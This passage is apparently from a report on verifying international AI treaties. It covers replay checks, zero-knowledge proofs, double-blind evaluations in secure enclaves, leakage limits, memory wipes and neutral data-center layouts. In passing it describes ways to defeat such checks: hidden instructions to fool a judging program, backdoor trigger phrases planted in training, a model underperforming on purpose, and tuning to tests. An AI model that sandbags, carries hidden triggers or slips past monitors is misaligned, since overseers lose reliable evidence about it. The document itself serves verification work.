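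Inference naturally has this property. Once the developer commits to a fixed copy of its model and code, any reply depends only on that copy and the conversation so far. Even a million-token conversation takes only about 2 megabytes, and the parties can set the limits to allow for it.

A large training run does not fit within such limits. To reproduce a late checkpoint from the fixed starting copy, the replay machine would need all the data and computation used up to that point. A run on a trillion tokens uses about a million times as much data as the longest conversation. The developer could try to cut the run into small steps, but each step takes the model's current state as an input. The weights alone of the model with 405 billion parameters are about 400,000 times larger than 2 megabytes.

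The verifier can therefore check random pairs on the developer's own replay machine without seeing the program. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data center could pass this test while running frontier training, even with a training method designed to fool it. If they are right, the check would remove much of the conflict between verification and secrecy, at least for a rule that allows inference and forbids training.

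The guarantee holds only while the fixed copy stays unchanged. Developers will want to install improved models, and each update is a chance to bring in the results of training done elsewhere. The parties would have to limit the frequency of updates and check where the new weights came from. The test also doesn't show whether a reply is dangerous, and it can't check compliance with a rule that permits training but bans certain data, because that requires someone or something to examine the data.

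### Proofs that need no shared cluster

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the replay machine with mathematics. Such a proof shows that its maker knows some secret *w* for which

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

without revealing *w*. Here *C* is a public calculation, such as the operations of a certain type of model. The query is *x*, the weights are *w* and the reply is *y*. The developer produces the proof on its own machines, and the verifier can check it anywhere. With further commitments, the query and reply can stay secret as well. The verifier still needs network taps or another independent source of commitments, since otherwise the developer could prove things about invented traffic.

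These proofs have a reputation for being impractically slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system called zkLLM, which needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and another 986 seconds to generate commitments. They also cite a calculation that treats each token as a separate pass, so that a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days to prove, not counting the commitments. Cankaya instead assumes one pass over the complete reply, which already exists when the audit begins, and estimates that proving it takes about 13 minutes.

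The developer also has to prove only the replies that the verifier picks. Cankaya calculates what zkLLM could achieve if the fleet of 200,000 chips used a model of this size. The last column below converts the undetected share into a number of replies.

| Chips making proofs | Share of the fleet | Proofs per day | False share that a clean day rules out, with 95% confidence | Equivalent in replies per day |
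|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 110 | above 2.7% | 460 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 | above 0.28% | 48 million |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | above 0.028% | 4.8 million |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | above 0.0028% | 480,000 |

With 2,000 chips, the 1 percent of computing power assumed for replay, proofs would limit the developer to about 240,000 replies. Replay at one-tenth of normal efficiency would limit the developer to about 3,000. Proofs are therefore about 80 times weaker for the same hardware, but about three chips could produce 240,000 replies in a day, so the limit would still be strict enough for many rules. This makes the usual objection, that proofs take too much computing power, much weaker.

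However, the calculation leaves out the time for commitments, which would more than double the cost if every proof needed new ones. Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to make each proof only 10 times more expensive, but this extrapolates from models of up to 13 billion parameters. Most current proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, which a developer may consider a trade secret. And they work with whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. This mismatch would again require a tolerance, or else a proof that reproduces the chip's rounding, which nobody has yet made practical.

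Baker and colleagues report an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote this estimate and propose to avoid the increase by proving only small parts of the run. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and architecture before training. During the run, the chips would hash selected intermediate values in every layer, and taps would hash the traffic between servers. When the verifier challenged a step, the developer would rerun it on its own chips. The proof would confirm that the rerun values match the earlier hashes and that a random selection of the operations is correct.

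Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that pays for determinism, and producing the proofs would cost extra. They think a working prototype could be ready about three years after their June 2026 paper. So far the scheme is a plan with 13 open research problems. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both central to today's leading systems.

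Cankaya treats proofs as a backup until they mature and prefers replay in isolated rooms for now. That preference makes sense for a treaty needed soon, since replay also lets the cluster run any other test on the data it has opened. But proofs would remove the developer's greatest risk, because no machine built by its rival would handle its secrets.

### What an exact match leaves open

Replay can show that a declaration is accurate, but accurately declared work can still be harmful. If an approved model helps a customer plan a cyberattack, the replay machine will produce the same reply, find that it matches the record bit for bit, and pass it. Cankaya's working paper describes the use of approved models for forbidden purposes as the hardest violation to detect. The cluster needs a separate program to judge what the reply means, and a developer could try to fool that program by hiding instructions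 in the text.

The same is true of training. A developer could include examples that teach its model to behave dangerously whenever it sees a secret phrase. If the transcript accurately listed those examples, a replay would recreate the hidden behavior.

Work that is harmless in itself can also serve a forbidden project elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a large part of reinforcement learning is inference, such as having a model attempt tasks and scoring the results. A developer with 95 percent of its computing power under verification could use that share to produce these attempts, then secretly train on them with the other 5 percent. Replaying the declared work would not reveal the training, because every declared reply would be genuine.

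## Testing secret models with secret tests

Replay can confirm what a developer's chips did, but the verifier has to test the model itself to learn whether it would help someone build a weapon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* names three difficulties with doing this between states: making sure the right model is tested, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. A mutually verified cluster can help identify the model and protect the secrets, but it cannot make up for weak tests or a model that underperforms on purpose.

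### Why both sides keep secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which the developer and the evaluator each need something the other wants to hide. Even modest disclosures can reveal a developer's secrets. For example, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens make test results more precise but can also reveal the width of the model's internal layers.

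A developer that sees the verifier's questions could train on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves.

Knowing a test's procedure can be enough to cheat on it. Volkswagen's cars detected the official American emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had run, and changed their behavior accordingly. Bucknall and colleagues think this would have been much harder if the company had known less about the test. An AI developer would not even need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and keeps control of the model.

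Outside evaluators usually send their questions to a model on the company's servers. The company may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluators cannot check. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. The company could instead give evaluators the model's weights, but *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case in which a leading company did so to protect a benchmark.

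Secrecy can also make tests less effective. After one outside audit, Anthropic staff wrote that knowing more about the method would have let them help the evaluators find more problems. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access to the model could replace much of this help and keep the evaluators independent.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*Double Blind Evals* describes a procedure built on PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined. In the opening case, the company would bring its model to the neutral site, and the rival state would bring, say, 10,000 questions about biological weapons.

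1. The parties agree on the purpose of the test, the format of the result and who receives it. Each can supply a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model that accepts the same commands, so that the other side can write and debug its code.
2. Both sides review the code and check the machines' attestation.
3. Each side sends its encrypted data to the cluster, which checks the weights against the developer's earlier commitment.
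4. Both sides approve the final program, which cannot run otherwise.
5. The cluster puts the questions to the model, scores the replies, releases the agreed result and erases everything else.

Reviewing the code is difficult because the program that runs a model may contain trade secrets. *Double Blind Evals* points out that these programs consist of elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that reveal nothing on their own. The developer can therefore black out the sensitive parts, while software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. The verifier can black out parts of its own code under the same rule.

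The commitment has to identify the right version of the model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) extends this check to the model that customers use. The test machine signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, then publishes the statement in a log. When a machine later loads the model to serve customers, it hashes the weights and stops if they differ from the tested ones.

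That check is too strict for some tests. To measure a model's full capabilities, evaluators often need a version without safeguards, and its hash will differ from that of the customer version. The parties then need evidence that one version came from the other. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a protected machine compresses a model and signs the hashes of the original and the compressed copy. They suggest that the same step could also cover further training, so a machine could sign a statement that it had added the safeguards and changed nothing else.

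### How a developer can trust a test it cannot read

A verifier could use a hidden test to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern. Even a yes-or-no answer could expose a weakness in the developer's armed forces.

The general principle is to build the infrastructure in the open and keep only the content of the tests secret. Outsiders can then look for flaws in the shared code, and each state can hold test questions that it never shows to anyone.

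The scoring code should be open to the developer, even if the test questions are secret. Suppose the verifier hides one camouflage picture among 9,999 legitimate questions. If the code counts every question equally, which the developer can check by reading it, the picture can change the total by at most one, and the verifier cannot tell from the total how the model responded to it. A hidden scoring program could ignore the other questions and report the answer to this one as the verdict. Restricting the program to a list of approved functions would not prevent that, because ignoring answers requires no network access. The verifier must then accept that the developer will know how it measures success and may tune the model accordingly.

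Open scoring doesn't help if most of the questions are a disguised intelligence operation. Harack and colleagues suggest several ways to test the tests:

- Experts from a neutral state read the questions and vouch for them.
- A public program searches the questions for forbidden subjects. The verifier can study this program and try to evade it, but doing so takes effort.
- Several states write private checking programs and compare the results. If the programs disagree, the parties investigate further.
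- The verifier declares exactly what its test measures. The cluster then swaps some of the hidden content for jointly written content with the same declared purpose. A sharp change in the results would suggest that the declaration was false.
- The verifier commits to its questions before it learns which checks they will face. This works only once per check, because the verifier can prepare for any check it has already seen.

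Someone also has to check the checking programs, and Harack and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress. Their last safeguard is the developer's right to refuse a test, but refusing a plainly harmless one would look like an admission of guilt, so a developer could not use this right freely.

Tests of the developer's code are even harder to agree on. A program that checks for one training technique reveals whether the developer uses it, and a series of such programs could reveal much of the developer's method. But if the developer sees the checks first, it can write code that passes them while defeating their purpose. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to keep proposing alternatives, and don't know where that process would end.

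### What a verdict can give away

A fixed output format strictly limits how much information can leak. Ten thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 10,000 bits, or about 1.25 kilobytes. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, are 800 million times larger, so nobody could steal them through these answers.

However, a few bits can reveal a lot if the verifier chooses its questions well. Each one-bit answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 answers can pick out one item among about a million. A verifier that knew a model's layer width was between 1 and 65,536 could find the exact width with 16 questions.

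The parties can reduce the leakage by aggregation, which means combining many answers into one result.

| What leaves after 10,000 questions | Maximum information | What the verifier cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| A mark for each question | 10,000 bits | The wording of the replies |
| Scores for ten subjects | about 100 bits | Which questions the model failed |
| One total score | about 13 bits | Which subjects it failed |
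| Pass or fail | 1 bit | How close it came to the limit |

The result gets harder to interpret with each step down the table. A model that gives dangerous replies to 30 of the 10,000 questions would score 99.7 percent, but those 30 failures could be scattered mistakes or complete instructions for one weapon.

Aggregation also fails if the verifier can repeat a test with small changes. The verifier could run 10,000 questions, then run them again with the camouflage picture as an extra question. The difference between the two totals would reveal the answer to that question.

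Limiting the number of tests makes it harder to leak secrets through the results. At 50 yes-or-no verdicts a year, leaking a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would take 1,600 years. Leaking the layer width would still take only 16 verdicts, so the parties have to review the questions as well as limit their number. The main drawback for the verifier is that it may run out of tests when it needs to investigate a strange result.

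Query limits also protect the verifier, because the developer can learn from verdicts. *Double Blind Evals* mentions a leading company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best one. If a developer submitted 27 versions to a test of 500 questions, and each version had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would put the best score about 4.5 percentage points above the true level. On a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score is the goal, the developer could pick the version with the lowest score.

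The parties could also add random noise to the results. Differential privacy, the usual method, guarantees that for any possible result,

Pr(result with a record) ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr(result without it),

and the same with the two sides exchanged. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. For a simple count, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/*ε*. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that works this way. A language model inside a trusted execution environment analyzes data from a voice-recording app, and Google's analysts see only noisy totals. With *ε* = 1, the noise changes a count by 1 on average. The guarantee holds even if an analyst writes a question to single out one user.

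Differential privacy is much less suitable for enforcing a treaty, because noise that hides any single record also hides a single violation. When searching the company's training data for forbidden files with *ε* = 1, the verifier could easily tell a thousand forbidden files from none, but it would be wrong about 30 percent of the time when deciding between one file and none. The privacy loss also adds up over repeated questions. To keep the total at 1 over 100 questions, each would need *ε* = 0.01, and the average error would grow to 100 files.

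Adding noise is useful mainly for large totals and works less well for yes-or-no verdicts. Reversing one verdict in ten at random would cut the information in each to about half a bit, but it would also falsely accuse an honest developer one time in ten. Aggregation and query limits are therefore better tools for verdicts.

### Trials in secure enclaves

Researchers have tried private evaluation in secure enclaves, another name for trusted execution environments. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot that OpenMined ran in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The pilot used an H100 enclave in Microsoft's cloud. Neither side risked a real secret, because the model, GPT-2, was already public and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset.

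Preparing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest working out what they were approving. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which a company with a secret design would not accept.

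Schnabl and colleagues' 2025 prototype came closer to a sealed audit, since only one combined result leaves the enclave. The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud without an AI chip, so they had to compress the openly available 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to 4-bit numbers. They gave the compressed model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks and compared it with the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip.

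| | Compressed model in the enclave | Full model on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave caused little of the delay. The same number of processor cores produced 2.04 tokens per second outside it, so the enclave slowed the work by only about 10 percent. The difference in knowledge scores matters more for a treaty. If a rule banned models that scored above 55 percent, the compressed copy would pass even though the original would fail.

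The prototype's designers add that parties could repeat an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers and decide later which result to believe. As with Cankaya's duplicate machines, this makes the result more trustworthy but puts the secrets at greater risk, because a single compromised enclave could leak them.

In 2026, two organizations used the method to protect real secrets from each other for the first time. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside groups had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished questions from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute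 used its own private questions about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the replies.

*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on these trials, gives no scores for the model. The trials show that a major company and outside evaluators were willing to trust such a system with real secrets, but they are weaker evidence that it would satisfy rival states.

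One reason is that Google played too many roles. It owned the model and the cloud, and its own service signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite using only open-source parts, so AVERI could not fully inspect it or confine it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to check that it matched the published source, because each build includes private signing keys.

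The model's replies also left the enclave, and they can reveal far more than a verdict would. AVERI decrypted the replies, and its staff scored them. At the earlier figure of 17.2 bits per token, a 300-token reply can carry up to about 5,000 bits. That leak matters little for a model that customers can already query, but it could be serious for an unreleased one.

The model also had to fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting co-hosted by the research group FAR.AI, says that confidential computing is typically not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. *Double Blind Evals* names larger clusters as the next step. But it found, as in 2024, that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing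 overhead. Both would probably be even harder for rival states.

### When a person has to judge

AVERI's staff could read the replies and decide which were harmful. If only a verdict may leave the cluster, something inside it has to decide. A language model could do it, much as the one in Google Research's system reads private data, but both sides would have to trust its verdicts. Harack and colleagues consider letting a human assessor look at the evidence in cases that automated tests cannot settle.

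Human assessors could notice problems that no test covers, or try to disprove an automated result. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive source code under tight physical controls, which provides some precedent. But a person can read only a tiny part of a large dataset. At 250 words a minute, reading a trillion tokens, or roughly 750 billion words, would take about 5,700 years without a break. Assessors would therefore see mostly what their software selected for them. They could contribute more on short documents, such as a plan setting out what a model may do for its users.

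Harack and colleagues outline a scheme in which the assessor works inside the neutral data center and sees only the material the developer has agreed to show. After each judgment, the assessor sends both sides a single bit indicating whether the material complies. How to send the bit is an open question. One suggestion is a flag that both sides can watch from far outside the building.

The one-bit limit stops working once assessors go home, because they can easily remember the main idea of a training method. Harack and colleagues therefore propose restrictions on assessors' later work. A moderate version would ban them from working for any state or major AI company for several years. An extreme version would require them to live and work for years in an isolated place that the developer had checked. Harack and colleagues think the extreme version would be unworkable in most cases, but might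 be worth keeping in reserve for a dispute that could otherwise destroy the agreement.

One-bit reports also make mistakes hard to correct, since the developer cannot answer an accusation that comes without reasons. Using three assessors instead of one would make mistakes rarer, but more people would know the developer's secrets. If each assessor were wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only about 3 percent of the time.

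## Using one cluster for both development and audit

With an audit-only cluster, the developer trains its models elsewhere, so the parties need commitments, couriers and replay to connect that training to the files under test. Training at the neutral site would make part of this effort unnecessary, but it requires constant changes and a lot of traffic, which make an audit harder to protect.

### The case for training at the neutral site

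Harack and colleagues list four advantages of moving large amounts of computing power into neutral data centers.

- Models and training data never have to leave the building for checking, because audits can run on neighboring machines. This makes the system simpler and gives hackers fewer places to attack.
- The verifier will probably trust a neutral site somewhat more than a site that the developer runs, even if the developer tries hard to prove its honesty.
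- A few large sites probably mean fewer data centers to monitor, which lowers the total cost of verification.
- A developer that left the agreement would risk losing the chips it kept there, which makes its promise to stay more credible. Rival states could move their chips in gradually, at the same pace.

The first advantage doesn't depend on neutral ownership. Cankaya's audit room, for example, is inside the developer's own data center. The other three advantages are stronger reasons for a neutral site, although with fewer, larger sites, a single security failure exposes more.

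Sharing a site also lets the verifier act earlier. An audit after training can find a violation only once the forbidden model exists. At a shared site, the parties could check the training data, code and settings before training starts, then test unfinished versions of the model during training. Harack and colleagues note that the parties could stop the run if dangerous abilities emerged. Such tests would have to be automatic, fast and cheap, because the parties would repeat them many times.

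### Where the two uses conflict

Harack and colleagues think that a site used only for verification could be largely or even fully air-gapped. That would be very difficult at a site where people develop models.

| | Development | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Changes constantly | Stays fixed once both sides approve it |
| Links between machines | Fast links across the whole site | Fast links within a few racks |
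| Outgoing data | Logs, results, finished models | Hashes, alarms, verdicts |
| Repairs | Daily at a large site | A few a year |
| People on site | Engineers and technicians | A few vetted staff |
| Internet tools | Often needed | None |

Frequent code changes would overwhelm any system that requires approval in advance. In OpenMined's 2024 pilot, preparing and approving one tiny evaluation took 28 minutes. At that rate, 50 code changes a day would take more than 23 hours to prepare and approve. The parties could instead let new code run immediately, record a hash of each version and check a sample later, but then unreviewed code would run every day in the same building as the audit.

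Fast links are hard to monitor. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the data center costs. But a large training run depends on traffic between the machines inside, which is much heavier. Operators would probably have to introduce taps on these internal links in phases and check links at random.

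*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that staff at a trusted data center could have limited contact with the outside world. A handful of auditors might accept this for a few months, but hundreds of engineers probably would not. The engineers could work remotely, but every log and error message they needed would then have to leave the building.

This outgoing traffic creates the most serious conflict. Most of the data that legitimately leaves a development site goes to the developer, who must not see the verifier's test questions. Ten thousand questions of 1,000 characters each take up about 10 megabytes, so someone could hide all of them in 1 percent of a one-gigabyte log.

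### Work that relies on the internet

Suppose the company from the opening case trains its model to do research online. The model sends a request, receives a page and generates its next step, millions of times over. The gateway can hash every request and page. A replay machine can then use the recorded page instead of fetching it again, and the model's next step should match the original.

However, the match doesn't show who wrote the page or why. An accomplice could run the website and hide the results of a secret training run in its pages. The model's requests could also carry data out. If each request went to one of about a million possible addresses, the choice of address could carry 20 bits, so 1,000 requests per second could carry 20 kilobits per second. Harack and colleagues warn that this two-way flow may create problems that nobody can solve.

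The parties could store a fixed copy of part of the web at the site and train the model on that. They could then close the internet connection, but the copy would become outdated, and it could not replace services that act on the world, such as an online shop. A developer that sells AI agents would probably have to do some of its training elsewhere, so the neutral site would cover less of its work.

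### Three possible layouts

With separate buildings, the developer trains in one and the parties run audits in the other. The two-site scheme and the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues both work this way. The audit building can have very strict rules without hindering the engineers, but the parties have to guard a second building and wait for data to arrive. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in under three minutes, while couriers serving an air-gapped site might need a day.

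Checking every step of training from another building would be much harder. If each step took ten seconds and produced a 2-terabyte update, the parties would need 16 such connections running constantly. Harack and colleagues expect heavy transfers like these to slow development.

With separate zones in one building, the data travel only a few meters and the audit can keep pace with training. One set of guards can protect both zones, which should make one building cheaper than two. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping groups of AI chips at least a few feet from other equipment to make their stray signals harder to pick up. An audit room would need much stronger shielding, because the developer's staff would work next door every day.

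In the third layout, the developer hands over its own machines for an audit and then takes them back. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues also put the model and the tests on one machine. This layout needs no extra chips or transfers of large files. But Harack and colleagues warn that putting tests on the training hardware may make them easier for the developer to extract.

Checks on customers' queries involve a similar choice. The machine that answers a query can check it immediately, but this slows the service and exposes the test. The machine can instead save its records for a separate facility to check, but forbidden use might then continue for some time before anyone notices.

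The table shows who might learn each secret if the protections failed.

| | Separate buildings | Separate zones | Same machines in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Thieves at either site, if they also get the keys to the copies | Thieves who get into the one building | Thieves at the site, or the verifier if its test program can send out large files |
| Training methods | The verifier, through a short leak from the audit building | The verifier, through a short leak that gets past the room and the outer walls | The verifier, if its program finds leftover code |
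| User data | The verifier or the host of the audit site, for the sampled conversations | The verifier, for the sampled conversations | The verifier, even for conversations outside the sample if a wipe fails |
| Test content | The developer, if data escape from the audit building | The developer, if data get through one wall | The developer, if any data survive until it gets the machines back |

The layouts differ most in how well they protect the test content, which is so small that even a slow leak could expose it. In a shared building, the developer's equipment could be a few meters from the leak.

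### Wiping machines between uses

If machines switch between development and audit, the parties have to clear them at each switch. Before an audit, the verifier wants to remove hidden programs and prepared answers. After the audit, it wants to delete its test questions before the developer takes the machines back. It cannot rely on the developer's machine to report accurately whether it has deleted everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments with a proof of secure erasure, which doesn't require the verifier to trust the machine.

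1. The verifier sends a short seed. From this, the machine calculates a long series of hashes, most of which depend on earlier ones, and writes them over its memory.
2. The verifier asks for the values at random locations and allows very little time for each answer.
3. If the answers are correct and on time, the machine must have stored the values. Memory full of these values has no room for anything else.

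The method fails if the machine can recalculate a missing value before the deadline. Amodo Design assumes a limit of one millisecond, in which the test server's processor could calculate 40,900 hashes. The machine therefore stores only values that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate.

Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) of memory requires storing 4.4 billion of these values, but the machine would have to calculate about 2,000 times as many to produce them. Amodo Design calculated that this would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small sections, each with its own series, made the process much faster. Scaled up to one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, it would take an estimated 43 minutes without disks.

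Disks are much slower. Amodo Design filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged about 170 megabytes per second overall, so filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling 15 terabytes would take about 24 hours.

The 24 hours in Amodo Design's results apply to 15 terabytes of storage. Amodo Design did not test a rack, although others have described the results as 24 hours to wipe one, with more than 100 terabytes left unwiped. According to its article, filling a whole rack would take 500 terabytes of data. To finish in 24 hours, the rack would have to write to more than 30 drives at once, which should be possible in principle but has not been tested.

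The 100-terabyte figure comes from a reading of Amodo Design's estimates that includes spare storage inside the drives. A computer normally cannot reach this storage, but a developer might reprogram the drives to use it. Amodo Design expects less than 1 gibibyte to remain unwiped once it has built a minimal operating system for the purpose. So small a remainder would be realistic only if the drives had no usable spare storage, or if the racks had no drives.

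Racks without drives would also make the 43-minute estimate more relevant. The parties would keep storage in separate cabinets, disconnect it during the wipe and load only approved files afterward. The estimate is for a single tray, so it would apply to a whole rack only if all the trays ran the procedure at the same time. It also excludes the questioning phase and software reloading.

A 24-hour wipe would take up 14 percent of a rack's week, and a 43-minute wipe about 0.4 percent. A weekly audit on the developer's machines needs one wipe before it and another after it, so wiping would take up 29 percent or about 0.9 percent of the rack's time.

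The parties also have to wipe all connected devices at the same time. Otherwise, the developer could move data to a second machine while the first was being wiped, then move it back. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it. Disconnecting a group of machines before wiping them would reduce this problem.

Even a successful wipe protects model weights much better than test questions. One gibibyte left unwiped could hold only about a thousandth of a one-terabyte model, but about 100 sets of 10,000 test questions. A rigged chip could also have hidden memory that the wipe never touches.

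### Plan A and the links between racks

Another proposal would prevent training at some sites. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would track down about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to "whitesites", data centers that each side could audit. Companies would both train and run models there. The sites' connections to the outside would be so slow that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades.

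Slow links inside the building serve a different purpose, which is to limit a site to inference. The racks in an AI data center usually share two networks. One carries the updates that chips exchange during training, and the other carries queries and replies. Plan A would physically remove the training network. The racks could still train over the remaining one, so it would need a speed limit too.

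Suppose each rack is limited to 10 megabytes per second. This is ample for text, since 72 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each would need less than 1 megabyte per second. Generating video would need far more bandwidth. An update for a trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits per parameter, would take about 28 hours to send, but in ordinary training, chips exchange such updates every few seconds.

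A developer could avoid part of this delay by letting each group of chips train its own copy of the model and exchange updates less often. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained this way with about 20 copies, which exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146. For a trillion-parameter model, the same compression would shrink 4 terabytes of updates to about 27 gigabytes, which would take 46 minutes to send. If 30 steps took five minutes, training would be about ten times slower than normal. This is a rough estimate, because a large data center would need far more copies, and the method might work less well with that many.

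A tenfold slowdown may not be enough. If 1.5 percent of all chips were hidden, which is possible under Astral Codex Ten's figures, the other 98.5 percent could still do more than six times as much forbidden training as the hidden ones, even when slowed tenfold. Frequent memory wipes would help, because each rack would lose any progress it hadn't already sent out over the slow link. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3 percent of the rack's time.

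These methods cannot work at a site meant for training. Permitted and forbidden training runs send the same kind of traffic between the same racks, so a bandwidth limit low enough to stop forbidden training would also stop permitted training. Wipes would erase the permitted model too. The developer could save the model elsewhere and reload it, but the verifier would then have to check where the reloaded version came from, which again requires commitments and replay. Whitesites that train models would therefore need checks on the data, the code and a sample of the training steps.

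Link limits could still help divide a large site. A hall without fast links would need fewer checks on its traffic, and inspectors can spot a new cable far more easily than an altered chip. The parties could then concentrate the more expensive checks on the halls used for training.

### When one flaw defeats both the work and its audit

If development and audit share hardware, a single flaw can undermine both. Suppose the training hall and the audit room use the same chips and firmware, and the developer discovers how to forge their attestations. It could run forbidden code in the hall and then make the audit machines report that everything was in order.

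Replay has a similar weakness. If someone has tampered with software that both sets of machines use, the original run and the replay may contain the same error and still match.

A standard formula from reliability engineering shows how much a small overlap matters. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker can defeat either system, and *β* the share of that chance that comes from flaws in both. The chance of defeating both is then roughly

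*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

Suppose *p* is 5 percent. With no shared flaws, the chance of defeating both systems is 0.25 percent. If one-tenth of *p* comes from shared flaws, the chance of defeating both rises to 0.7 percent, and if all of *p* does, it rises to 5 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows *p* or *β* for a real cluster.

Cankaya points out that an attacker can secretly practice on a replica of the whole system and strike only when the attack works reliably. If the audit uses different hardware and software, the attacker has to prepare a second attack and carry out both without getting caught. Identical chips in two buildings would not provide this protection, though separate buildings help with other failures that could affect both zones, such as a corrupt guard, a careless technician or a power cut that disables the cameras.

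Using different hardware makes replay harder, because exact matches are easiest to get on identical chips with identical software. But identical systems are also the most likely to share a failure. Cankaya's program, which imitates Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, could solve this problem for inference, but it doesn't yet cover training. For training, the parties might have to replay most samples on matching chips and a few on slower, independent machines.

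At a shared site, each side should at least have its own version of the small devices that hash data, compare results and control what leaves. Sharing some other parts, such as the cooling system, is much less dangerous.

### A site with 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a neutral site has 10,000 accelerators (AI chips) that cost $30,000 each. The developer trains models on 9,900 of them, and the parties set aside 100 for audits. Suppose also that neither side can fully inspect an advanced chip, that both worry most about leaks of short secrets such as test questions and training methods, and that audits can be delayed by a day.

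The audit chips cost $3 million out of $300 million, or 1 percent. That uses up Cankaya's ideal budget of less than 1 percent for the whole verification system, but is well below the working paper's upper limit of 10 percent. At 72 chips per rack, the audit chips fit in two racks. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, technicians would replace more than one a day in the training hall but only five a year in the audit racks. The audit racks could therefore stay sealed for about ten weeks at a time on average.

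Using the developer's machines in turn would save at most the price of those 100 chips, but the verifier would have to put its questions on machines that the developer gets back every week. Switching the entire site to audits once a week would be even less sensible, because the two wipes alone would use 0.9 percent of the site's computing time in the best case, almost as much as the 100 chips provide, and 29 percent if each wipe took 24 hours.

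That leaves separate zones or separate buildings, and under these assumptions separate buildings are the better choice. Anyone leaking test questions would have to get them out of a nearly sealed building instead of across one wall. Repairs and internet traffic would stay in the development building, and the audit chips could come from a different supplier. A building for two racks can be small, so it should cost little compared with $300 million of chips. If both buildings were on the same guarded grounds, a short one-way cable could deliver the data, and models would never have to leave the site. The parties would still need separate guards for the audit building, so that one corrupt team could not compromise both.

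If the rules required the parties to stop a dangerous training run within minutes, an audit room next to the training hall would be better than a separate building, because the room could receive updates continuously. The verifier could use the room only for tests it could tolerate having leaked, and keep its most sensitive questions for the separate building.

The developer's machines could also help with an occasional large replay. In the earlier example of a 90-day run on 10,000 chips, repeating one of its 1,000 segments took 900 chip-days. The 100 audit chips would need nine days, while 1,000 borrowed chips could finish in less than one day, plus the time to wipe them first. Replay uses no secret test questions, so returning the machines would not expose any.

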